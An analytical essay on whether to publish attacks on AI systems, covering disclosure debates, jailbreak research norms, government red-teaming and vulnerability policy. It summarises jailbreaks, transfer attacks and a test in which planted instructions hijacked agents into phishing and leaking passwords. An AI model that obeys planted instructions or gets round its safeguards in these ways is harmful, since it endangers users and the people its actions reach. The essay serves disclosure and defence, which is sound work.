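In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, a publication helps only attackers who can use the knowledge and would not have had it otherwise. These attackers are in the "Goldilocks zone", between those too unskilled to use the knowledge and those skilled enough not to need it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 would-be attackers, 10 could invent a technique and another 90 could follow a research paper about it. The paper would equip those 90, while a finished program that anyone can run could also equip the remaining 900. A researcher can therefore limit the harm by publishing the idea without the program, although others may soon write one.

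Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasons this way, everything gets published. The chance that attackers will discover the technique themselves still counts, because no agreement among researchers can prevent it.

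For defenders, the benefit depends on whether they already knew of the problem and how many more people would start working on a solution. It also depends on whether a good solution exists and what it costs to get it to everyone at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ most on the last two points:

| Published knowledge | Available defence | Getting it to the people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | A patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
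| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Giving up the master-key system | Someone has to change the locks in every building |
| How to imitate a person's voice with AI | Software that detects fakes, with some false alarms | It might have to monitor telephone calls |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none against a nuclear bomb | Shelters help a little, but the research doesn't improve them |

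They expect AI research to favour attackers more often than software research does, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits. For example, people recognise one another by voice, and criminals had already used an artificial copy of a chief executive's voice to trick a company by phone. A software update can't change that habit. Detection is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade it. When the builders of Grover, a program that generates fake news articles, filtered its output with their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them.

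Defenders may also need publication less than attackers do, because a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers who could discover the same ideas. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so a paper that would worsen misuse might still be worth publishing.

Most of these examples concern AI as a weapon against people, whereas an adversarial attack reveals a weakness in an AI system. The same factors can favour publishing such attacks. The developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak for every user at once, as the owner of a website can fix a bug. Nobody can do that for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. When one technique works on both kinds of model, there may therefore be reason to delay publication so that the developer can fix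 the hosted model, but the delay does not help fix the downloaded copies.

This comparison assumes that a developer's repair works. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, says that a security researcher told Anthropic about two jailbreaks and that the company marked them "resolved". The researcher later retried one and says that Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts. The report relies on this one person's account. If it is accurate, someone who waits for a developer to announce a fix may gain nothing, and should test the fix before publishing.

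Gleave proposes improving jailbreak disclosure by adopting norms from software security, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this kind of borrowing. The proposal is easier to defend for hosted models, where a central fix is at least possible. Gleave also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If so, the people most likely to do harm can already use such techniques, and researchers can't assume that only other researchers will read their papers.

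### The case against relying on secrecy

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, draw the opposite lesson from computer security. They accept that hiding a design makes attacks harder, because the attacker first has to find out how the system works, but they object to relying on secrecy. An owner who mainly relies on it may feel safe until the design leaks, and then has little other protection. Secrecy also weakens designs over the years, because fewer people can look for mistakes.

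One of their examples is anonymised data. Companies and governments used to remove names from records and treat the result as safe to share. In the 2000s, researchers showed that they could identify people in data published by AOL and Netflix. Organisations became more cautious, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit how much a published result reveals about any one person. The attacks, like a break of AES, came too late for people whose records were already public, but they helped people whose records might otherwise have been released later.

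An attack also stays secret only until someone else finds it. If someone else has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw each month, the chance that nobody has found it after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. A second group independently discovered the attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models and published it a week after Carlini's team did.

Hall and colleagues write that much of the security community's knowledge on this subject survives as "folklore and institutional memory". Their case therefore draws on decades of practical experience rather than measurements comparing open systems with secret ones. It gives good reason to think that outside scrutiny improves security, but it does not show by how much, or whether the improvement outweighs the help to attackers in a particular case.

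Hall and colleagues don't recommend publishing everything at once. Security researchers generally favour telling the owner first and the public eventually. Hall and colleagues caution against copying this procedure exactly for AI, because a flaw in a model may expose the people whose data trained it, as well as the developer and the users, and the interests of these groups can conflict. Complete openness may also make a system less useful, because people can game it once they know which measure it tries to maximise. Hall and colleagues see no good parallel to this problem in security.

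Their position is thus closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups accept some temporary secrecy, and they differ mainly in how often they expect publication to lead to a working defence. That frequency depends more on the type of flaw than on whether the system uses AI.

### A game of matching models

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) models a small part of this debate mathematically. The attacker can't see or query the target and has to rely on transfer from a substitute model. The defender deploys either an ordinary image classifier or one hardened against attack, and the attacker chooses between the same two types for the substitute. The attacker's payoff is the share of images that the target gets wrong, which the defender wants to keep low.

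To obtain realistic payoffs, Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks using 181 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 18 as substitutes and 163 as targets. Attackers usually did best with a substitute of the same type as the target. On CIFAR-10, ordinary targets misclassified 77.4 per cent of images, averaged over the nine attacks, when the substitute was ordinary and at most 28.2 per cent when it was hardened. For hardened targets, the averages were 14.8 per cent with ordinary substitutes and 19.4 to 21.3 per cent with hardened ones.

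An attacker therefore benefits from knowing the defender's choice. For one of the nine attacks, called VNI-FGSM, the error rates on ImageNet were:

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces which model it will deploy, the attacker picks the matching substitute. The defender then expects an error rate of 58.16 per cent with an ordinary model and 36.41 per cent with a hardened one, so it deploys the hardened one.

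A defender who keeps the choice secret can pick at random. If q is the probability of deploying the ordinary model, the attacker can expect one of two results:

ordinary substitute: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q)

hardened substitute: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The two are equal, at 36.07 per cent, when q is 0.2153. The attacker can't do better with either substitute or any mixture of them. Secrecy has lowered the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.41 to 36.07 per cent.

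Fenaux and colleagues made the same comparison for each attack on each image collection. Transparency hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security even when the defender reveals only whether the model is hardened. But the harm is small, and the calculation uses a single model per collection to represent all hardened substitutes, so differences of a few tenths of a point could change with another model.

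The defender needs to hide only the outcome of the random draw, like the key to a cipher. Even if the defender published the design of both models and the odds of 21.53 to 78.47, the attacker would get no more than 36.07 per cent. Openness hurts the defender in the game because an open defender must commit to one model and can't announce odds instead. The result is therefore compatible with Hall and colleagues' advice against relying on a hidden design.

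The model leaves out most of what makes publication controversial. It includes no researcher deciding whether to publish an attack and no outsider who studies an open system and reports its flaws. The two players play only once, so the attacker can't try one substitute, see it fail and switch to the other. The payoffs also assume that every image is an attack. In ordinary use most images are harmless, and on those the undefended CIFAR-10 targets averaged 94.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.7 per cent for the defended ones. A defender who expects few attacks might therefore prefer an undefended target, whatever the attacker knows.

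The study illustrates a benefit of openness that the game leaves out. Earlier researchers had tested transfer attacks only with ordinary substitutes. With an ordinary substitute, the best of the nine attacks raised the error rate of hardened CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points, compared with 17.19 points for the best attack with a hardened substitute. Anyone who relied on the earlier tests had therefore underestimated the danger by more than 12 points, far more than the largest harm from openness in the game. Publishing this finding also showed attackers which substitutes to use, and the game can't be used to weigh that help to attackers against the warning to defenders.

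### Jailbreak papers that teach nothing new

The case for publishing an attack paper depends on it containing something worth knowing. Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, argues that many no longer do. The first jailbreak papers showed that users could get past a model's refusals, and later ones introduced approaches such as GCG and jailbreaks written by other language models. Since then, according to Rando, researchers have mostly competed for slightly higher success rates on well-known weaknesses.

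Rando would accept a jailbreak paper at a major conference if it reveals a new weakness in a model or defence that is supposed to be robust. Papers on new kinds of system, such as agents or models that take images as well as text, also qualify. A paper that only offers another fictional scenario does not qualify, because researchers already know that role-play works. A small change that gets an old attack past a patch does not qualify either, because researchers also know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

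Research on buffer overflows is the model for this. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold, and an attacker uses the excess to take control. After a famous early article on the technique, the important work found new ways to exploit or prevent overflows. Security researchers did not write hundreds of papers that each overflowed one more program.

Basin and Capkun (2012), in *The Research Value of Publishing Attacks*, proposed a similar test for computer security in general. They cite a scan of about 37.5 million lines of well-managed open-source code that found 16,884 defects, so finding one more teaches researchers little. In their view, an attack is most valuable when it corrects researchers' assumptions about the attacker. For example, in 1978 Needham and Schroeder published a method for two computers to confirm each other's identity. Eighteen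 years later, Gavin Lowe showed that a legitimate participant could defeat it by running two sessions at once. After that, designers who had been thinking about outsiders also considered attacks by insiders.

An old method can pass these tests if its target is new. The 2025 audit of twelve defences for language models relied largely on familiar kinds of search, but it showed readers that the near-zero attack success rates reported for most of those defences were wrong.

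One objection Rando discusses is that authors are poor judges of their own papers' importance. Rando accepts this and suggests that they consult colleagues and reviewers early. Another is that incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge. Rando largely agrees, but would rather see those people start on more promising problems. A third is that models are becoming more robust. Rando replies that much of the improvement comes from closed systems with many components, which are harder to study, and that people have still broken all of them in some way.

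A further objection is that researchers use attacks to measure robustness, so a better attack can change the result. Rando answers that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG, so the small improvements go unused. That was a fair point in early 2025, but the gains since then have not all been small. In the *Claudini* experiments of 2026, programs that built on existing methods succeeded far more often against a safety model than any earlier method had. A tester using only the earlier methods would have greatly overestimated that model's safety.

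The more scientifically valuable an attack is, the more dangerous it often is. A new weakness in a well-defended model interests researchers because nobody knew about it, and attackers can exploit it for the same reason. Another variant of a familiar role-play prompt teaches researchers little, though it may still be useful to an unskilled attacker while it works.

### Pliny's withheld technique

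Pliny the Liberator is the online name of someone known for jailbreaking new models soon after their release. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards shortly after the model came out in June 2026. In July, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak technique but did not publish it.

Under Carlini's rule, what Pliny should do depends on why the technique works. If developers can block it, Pliny should tell them and wait. If it exploits something that all language models share, no patch will come and the rule favours publishing at once. But the reason behind the rule applied to Glaze and doesn't apply here. Artists who learned that Glaze was broken could stop relying on it. The victim of an attack planned with a jailbroken chatbot may never have used one, so can't avoid the danger by giving it up. The Berkeley students, whom Carlini kept quiet to protect, were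 in the same position.

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors favour silence in the same case where Carlini's rule favours publication. Publishing a universal technique that takes almost no skill to copy would equip nearly everyone who wanted to misuse a model. If there is also no patch, defenders gain little from publication. Hall and colleagues' argument implies that silence would have limited effect, because others are looking for universal jailbreaks too and some will not announce what they find.

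Rando's question is whether the technique reveals a new kind of weakness. If it does, it deserves a paper, and defenders can't learn from it unless they see it. If it is another variation on role-play, research loses nothing if it stays secret. But while it is secret, outsiders can't tell which it is, or whether it works as claimed.

Publication could also make ordinary users lose access to models. The US government had just suspended Fable 5 over a different jailbreak report, and AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government had also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If officials reacted the same way to a technique that worked on many models, they could suspend or restrict all of them.

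Someone in Pliny's position has options between full publication and silence. They could ask an independent tester to confirm that the technique works, share it privately with the affected developers, and then publish a description of the weakness without a working prompt. This would give researchers most of what they need and unskilled attackers little. However, skilled attackers might rebuild the prompt from the description, and people who had already downloaded a vulnerable open model could keep using the unrepaired copy.

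## Whether public attack research strengthens national defence

A government deciding whether to encourage published attacks has to think about rival states as well as criminals. Supporters of open attack research argue that it makes a country safer, because rivals will study its AI systems whether or not anyone at home publishes. The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will find the same flaws.
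2. Open research finds those flaws sooner than closed teams do.
3. Defenders can act on what researchers find.
4. Defenders gain more from the findings than attackers do.

Public attack research strengthens national defence only if four conditions hold. Rivals would have to find the flaws anyway, because otherwise secrecy would protect the country better. Open research must find flaws faster than closed teams, which could otherwise warn the country without publicising them. Defenders must be able to act on the warning, or publication would only show rivals what to attack. Defenders must also gain more from publication than attackers do, or it would do harm overall.

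### Who has made the argument

Two American policy reports presented adversarial examples as a national security problem. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, argued that attackers exploit the way AI systems learn, so there is no coding mistake to correct. Comiter compared these systems to German reconnaissance before D-Day, which mistook painted balloons for an army because it matched shapes in aerial photographs to tanks. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told developers to expect adversaries who are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

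Both reports support the premise that rivals will attack, but neither bases its recommendations on publishing more attacks. Comiter proposes compliance rules for organisations that use AI, while Lohn proposes backup systems and international restraint. Comiter and Lohn also doubt that anyone can repair the underlying flaws, which weakens the case that public attack research strengthens national defence.

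Bruce Draper, who ran a robustness programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, came closer to the full argument in 2021 by comparing the field with cryptography, which improved because designers let outsiders try to break their work. The open letter against the suspension of Fable 5 made a related case, but it concerned defenders' access to a tool. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that it wants its own staff and safety partners to find and fix major jailbreaks before attackers can use them, but a company can search for jailbreaks in private.

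### Whether rivals find the same flaws

Researchers in rival countries have found flaws in American systems. According to Lohn, Tencent, a leading Chinese technology company, demonstrated three attacks on Tesla cars in 2019. Two targeted machine-learning components, and one of those made a moving car veer. Tencent published its results, so the case doesn't show what a hostile state would find and keep secret.

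However, a rival may find different flaws from the defender. Suppose a system has N flaws that are equally easy to find. The defender finds and repairs k of them, and the rival independently finds m. On average, the repairs close km/N of the rival's flaws. If N is 40, k is 20 and m is 10, the repairs close an average of five of the rival's ten flaws. If N is 10,000 and k and m stay the same, the average is 0.02, so the repairs almost certainly close none of the rival's flaws.

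Neural networks resemble the second case. Lohn says that even the best-trained models have a seemingly infinite supply of imperfections. Blocking one adversarial image or jailbreak prompt therefore does little to hinder a rival, unless the fix covers the whole class of similar attacks. The estimate is too pessimistic where both sides search the same places with the same programs, because they will then find the same flaws more often than chance predicts.

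Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, made a similar point about ordinary software in a statement reproduced in Sauter's *Document* (2017). He argued that the government can't see which flaws its adversaries have found, so the flaws it discloses are unlikely to be the ones they exploit.

The direct evidence from neural networks is mixed on whether rivals would find the same weaknesses independently. Two groups independently discovered the attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models and published it within days of each other. But people used and studied the Go program KataGo for years without, as far as anyone knows, exploiting its weakness with rings of stones. Finding that weakness took a specially trained opponent, which a state could easily afford but might not think of building. Rivals will probably find weaknesses of the same general kind, but it is much less clear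 how soon.

### The rule for disclosing or keeping a software flaw

The US government has to estimate the chance of rediscovery whenever one of its agencies finds a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The agency could tell the maker, who can then issue a patch, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's computers. The government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps, based on the VEP's 2010 charter:

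1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State.
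4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out.
5. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

The board weighs the flaw's value for spying and military operations against the danger to the public, and considers whether the agency could get the same result another way. A revised charter published in 2017 states that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". The rule has large exceptions for flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under certain agreements. Between 2010 and 2013, agencies that should have followed the process did not.

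Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the first public count. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws, of which 29 were new to the review process and ten had been through it in earlier years. If the 29 were 90 per cent of all new submissions, agencies kept about three new flaws that year. Outsiders cannot check this because the government has not published how many flaws it kept or how many were exempt from review.

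Zero Day also cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND of one collection of zero-days. These flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or the maker removed them by accident. RAND estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of such a collection in a year. If that rate held steady, about 66 per cent (0.943⁷) would still be undiscovered after seven years. The true share is probably lower, because a foreign intelligence service that found one of the flaws would not have announced it.

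These figures count against the premise that rivals soon find whatever researchers find, but they apply to neural networks only by analogy. The VEP would also fit neural networks badly. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, notes that only newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known can enter the process. The general weakness of image classifiers to adversarial attacks has been public since 2013, so it could not qualify. A new universal jailbreak for one company's chatbot might qualify. But CERT/CC points out that anyone who exploits a secret flaw risks being observed, and a company that logs every request to its chatbot has a good chance of noticing the jailbreak.

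Joyce argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since adversaries would not do the same, and knew of no country that discloses everything it finds. But Joyce also thought it irresponsible to keep every flaw secret.

### Whether open research finds flaws sooner

A fair test of this premise would give an open group and a closed team the same system and the same number of hours. The audits of published defences partly resemble this test, because outsiders repeatedly broke defences whose designers had reported almost no successful attacks. But these outsiders were mostly professional researchers, and several who audited twelve language-model defences in 2025 worked at leading AI companies. The audits show the value of a second team with no stake in the result, but a closed second team might have done as well.

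Other comparisons of public and private testing have similar problems. The public found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's private testers had not, but the two groups attacked different versions of the safeguards. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release, yet Amazon's researchers got past some of its safeguards within three days of launch. But Amazon's team was also closed, and the seriousness of its finding is disputed. By the end of 2025, specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, working privately with developers, had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

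The evidence therefore favours having many independent searchers, whether or not they publish. A stronger argument for open research is that it supplied methods that closed teams use. Projected gradient descent and greedy coordinate gradient came from published papers, and government programmes have built on such work.

### What government programmes have produced

In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop theory, build defences and find better ways to test them. In 2021 DARPA released several of the results to the public. They included Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks on defences, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Armory works with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that the programme helped to extend. Google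 contributed teaching material on how to evaluate defences.

GARD made it easier to discover that a defence doesn't work, which is useful because many ineffective defences had passed weak tests. It did not produce the general guarantee of robustness that its name refers to. On the standard test with small photographs, the best classifiers still misclassify about a quarter of the images under attack.

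The 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sorts known attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. It also discusses the available defences and their limits. A company buying an AI system can use these categories to ask which attacks the seller tested. NIST could compile this guide and release it to the public only because researchers had published the attacks.

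*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, recommended both open and closed testing. It proposed a new DARPA-led programme on adversarial robustness and related problems, and a hackathon for academics to search AI systems for security vulnerabilities. It also recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, work with developers to evaluate leading American models, and that the government check rivals' models for weaknesses such as hidden backdoors. Because these are recommendations, they don't show what the testing achieved.

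In September 2025, CAISI published the results of attacks it had run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also built agents on the models and planted malicious instructions in material they read. The DeepSeek agents were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

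This evaluation is the clearest case of a government using public attack research for defence. Because the jailbreak was already well known, CAISI could use it to compare a rival's models with American ones, and could warn organisations that were considering the rival's models. But a well-known technique favours developers who have already trained their models to resist it. The evaluation doesn't show how well the American models would have resisted attacks designed for them, and CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to prevail.

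In November 2024 Britain announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with £8.22 million of initial government money. Its partners include GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, and the University of Oxford. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and publishes how long its jailbreaks took to find, but it sends the working jailbreaks to the developers instead of publishing them. OpenAI blocked the ones it received before launching GPT-5.6, so a government's attacks led directly to stronger safeguards without anyone having to publish the prompts.

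### What defenders can do with a finding

Lohn compares flaws in machine learning to flaws in hardware, which are notoriously hard to correct, rather than to ordinary software bugs. Finding a new attack usually takes fewer resources than retraining a model, so attackers can move faster. A defence may also work only against a narrow version of an attack. For example, a defence that works when the attacker limits the average change per pixel can fail when the attacker instead limits the largest change to any pixel.

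Some defences against one attack make another easier. Freezing a model prevents further data poisoning, but the model can't then adapt to new ways of evading it. Limiting the number of queries makes a model harder to copy, but reduces revenue for a company that charges for each query. Lohn considers differential privacy comparatively promising for protecting the people in the training data, but it usually reduces performance and doesn't hide traits that a whole group shares.

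Lohn's main hope is the system around the model. A car whose camera reads an altered Stop sign as a speed limit can still stop if its radar detects crossing traffic, if it sees other cars stopping, or if it knows that intersections usually have Stop signs. If, for example, the altered sign fools the camera 90 per cent of the time and the car's other checks independently miss the danger 5 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent of cases. Although engineers who read about the attack can't patch the network, they can stop relying on the camera alone.

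Under Comiter's compliance programmes, organisations would use the same knowledge before installing a system. They would consider how someone might attack it, make their data and models harder to reach, and plan how to limit the damage. Comiter would make the programmes compulsory for government systems, for companies that sell AI to the government and for high-risk private uses, and voluntary elsewhere. If the danger is too great, an organisation can decide not to use AI for the task, an option Lohn also recommends considering.

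Later experience supports a more mixed view than either report's. Developers of hosted models have blocked reported jailbreaks within weeks, and the maintainers of six of the ten image datasets open to the expired-domain attack added protection against it. KataGo's developers and others tried three kinds of repair, but new attacks defeated all three. Defenders can often fix a reported flaw by changing the data, the filters or the surrounding system, but much less often by changing the network itself.

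### The June 2026 executive order and Gold Eagle

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is meant to shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered to take part. The clearinghouse has to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities so that organisations don't duplicate one another's work. It also has to confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

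The order treats AI mainly as a tool for finding flaws in ordinary software. It doesn't mention adversarial examples, jailbreaks or prompt injection. Section 2(c) is meant to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. One of the laws it names is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Security researchers also worry about that law, and the order adds no protection for researchers acting in good faith.

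The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The clearinghouse had already begun to collect and rank vulnerabilities, but the announcement does not include the number of flaws repaired. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages the project and will search for flaws with models including Anthropic's Mythos. Outsiders submit their findings through a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

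Gold Eagle cannot force anyone to fix a flaw. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) describes it as mainly a coordinating body, and reports that the administration had not explained how it would protect the sensitive information it receives. A central list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but accepted that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

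That help matters because AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. A White House official told CyberScoop that the scale of discovery had jumped, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in July that AI-generated reports were overwhelming software maintainers. Suppose researchers report 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 200. The backlog would grow by 800 a month, and a rule that researchers publish after 90 days would reveal many flaws before maintainers had time to fix them. In that case, more attack research would help defenders only if they could also fix more flaws.

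The project also depends on companies' willingness to share what they know. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns that companies will hesitate if sharing exposes them to lawsuits, antitrust complaints or bad publicity (FDD, 2026). The law firm K&L Gates noted in July that the main legal protections for sharing such information were due to expire on 30 September (*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

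FDD lists "model behavior" among the information Gold Eagle needs, so the clearinghouse could eventually handle flaws in AI models too. Anthropic has promised to take part. For now, though, Gold Eagle's record can be used to judge how well the government handles software flaws, and it applies to neural networks only by analogy.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Published attack code is available to everyone, including rival states. To show how easy an attack was, Lohn altered a photograph of a building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence and the altered version a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence, though the two looked identical to a person. Lohn's team used published techniques to write many versions of the attack in one afternoon. Each version took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about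 a second on a free online service.

This example supports both sides. Open research has given attack tools to people who could not have invented them. But because those tools are already widely available, one more paper on the same technique helps a rival very little. Attacks that succeed where all earlier ones failed are harder to judge, because they are new to the rival as well as to the defender.

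Lohn adds that the United States is among the countries best placed to benefit from AI and so has the most to lose if it is vulnerable. Suppose country A runs 1,000 AI systems and country B runs 200, all with the same weakness. At first, each country's enemies know how to attack 10 per cent of its systems. Publishing the weakness lowers this share to 5 per cent if defenders can repair it, and raises it to 30 per cent if they can't.

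| | Exposed systems in A | Exposed systems in B |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 100 | 20 |
| Published and repaired | 50 | 10 |
| Published but not repaired | 300 | 60 |

With these invented figures, publication protects 50 systems in A if the repair works and exposes another 200 if it doesn't. On average, it protects more systems than it exposes only if the chance of a repair is above 80 per cent. The threshold is the same for B, but the possible gain and loss are both five times as large for A. The more a country uses AI, the more it can gain from publishing flaws it can fix and lose from publishing those it can't.

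Publication also exposes weaknesses in rivals' systems. Lohn notes that an army might make an enemy's weapons misidentify their targets, and Comiter suggests that people living under authoritarian governments could use adversarial attacks to evade surveillance. If CAISI's results for DeepSeek are typical of Chinese models, a published jailbreak may do more damage to them than to American ones. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the companies harmed could be in any country.

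Lohn nevertheless thinks that the benefits of using such attacks often don't outweigh the drawbacks. American restraint might encourage other countries to leave civilian systems and critical infrastructure alone, and might persuade AI researchers to work with the government. Lohn accepts that adversaries will decide for themselves, and offers no evidence that they would follow the American example.

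### Whether classified testing could replace publication

A government might get most of the warning without helping rivals if it tested AI systems in secret and told only their developers. Section 3 of the June order moves in this direction by setting up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It also lets the NSA director designate the most capable as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence, although ten days later the administration used export controls to suspend Fable 5.

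Those benchmarks measure how much a model can help an attacker, not how well it resists attack. Work on safeguards provides better evidence for closed testing. CAISI tested Fable 5's protections before and after Anthropic repaired them, and the British institute's private reports led OpenAI to block several universal jailbreaks. Both cases involve neural networks, so they don't depend on an analogy with software. They suggest that a developer who can fix a hosted model needs the working attack, but that there is usually no need to publish it.

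But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. The evaluation of SABRE, the image defence, went wrong because of an error that Carlini corrected by changing one line of public code. If a classified evaluation contained a similar error, few people could notice it. Intelligence agencies also don't collect information on whether software makers patch the flaws the government discloses to them, so ODNI could not report how many of the 39 flaws disclosed in 2023 had been fixed. Without that information, an agency can't know how much its secret testing helped.

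The agencies with the most expertise may also want to exploit what they find. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it has a seat on the board that decides which software flaws to keep secret. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often the agencies with offensive missions outvote the others. Katie Moussouris doubts that the board can judge the danger of keeping a flaw secret, since even Microsoft, where she used to work, finds it hard to learn which medical devices and banking machines contain a given piece of code.

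A classified warning cannot reach everyone who needs it. A hospital that runs a downloaded model has no security clearance, and neither do most people who build products on such models. In October, President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that the plan leaves out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already helps run Gold Eagle.

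Even agencies that do secret work see some value in outside researchers. On 15 July, according to *Policy Pulse*, the NSA joined other American, British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in publishing advice on how software companies should receive reports from independent researchers, including wording for a legal safe harbour. For AI models, a government could follow the British institute and publish its methods and results while giving working jailbreaks only to developers. Outsiders could then check much of the reasoning, but they would have to trust the government about whether the attacks worked.
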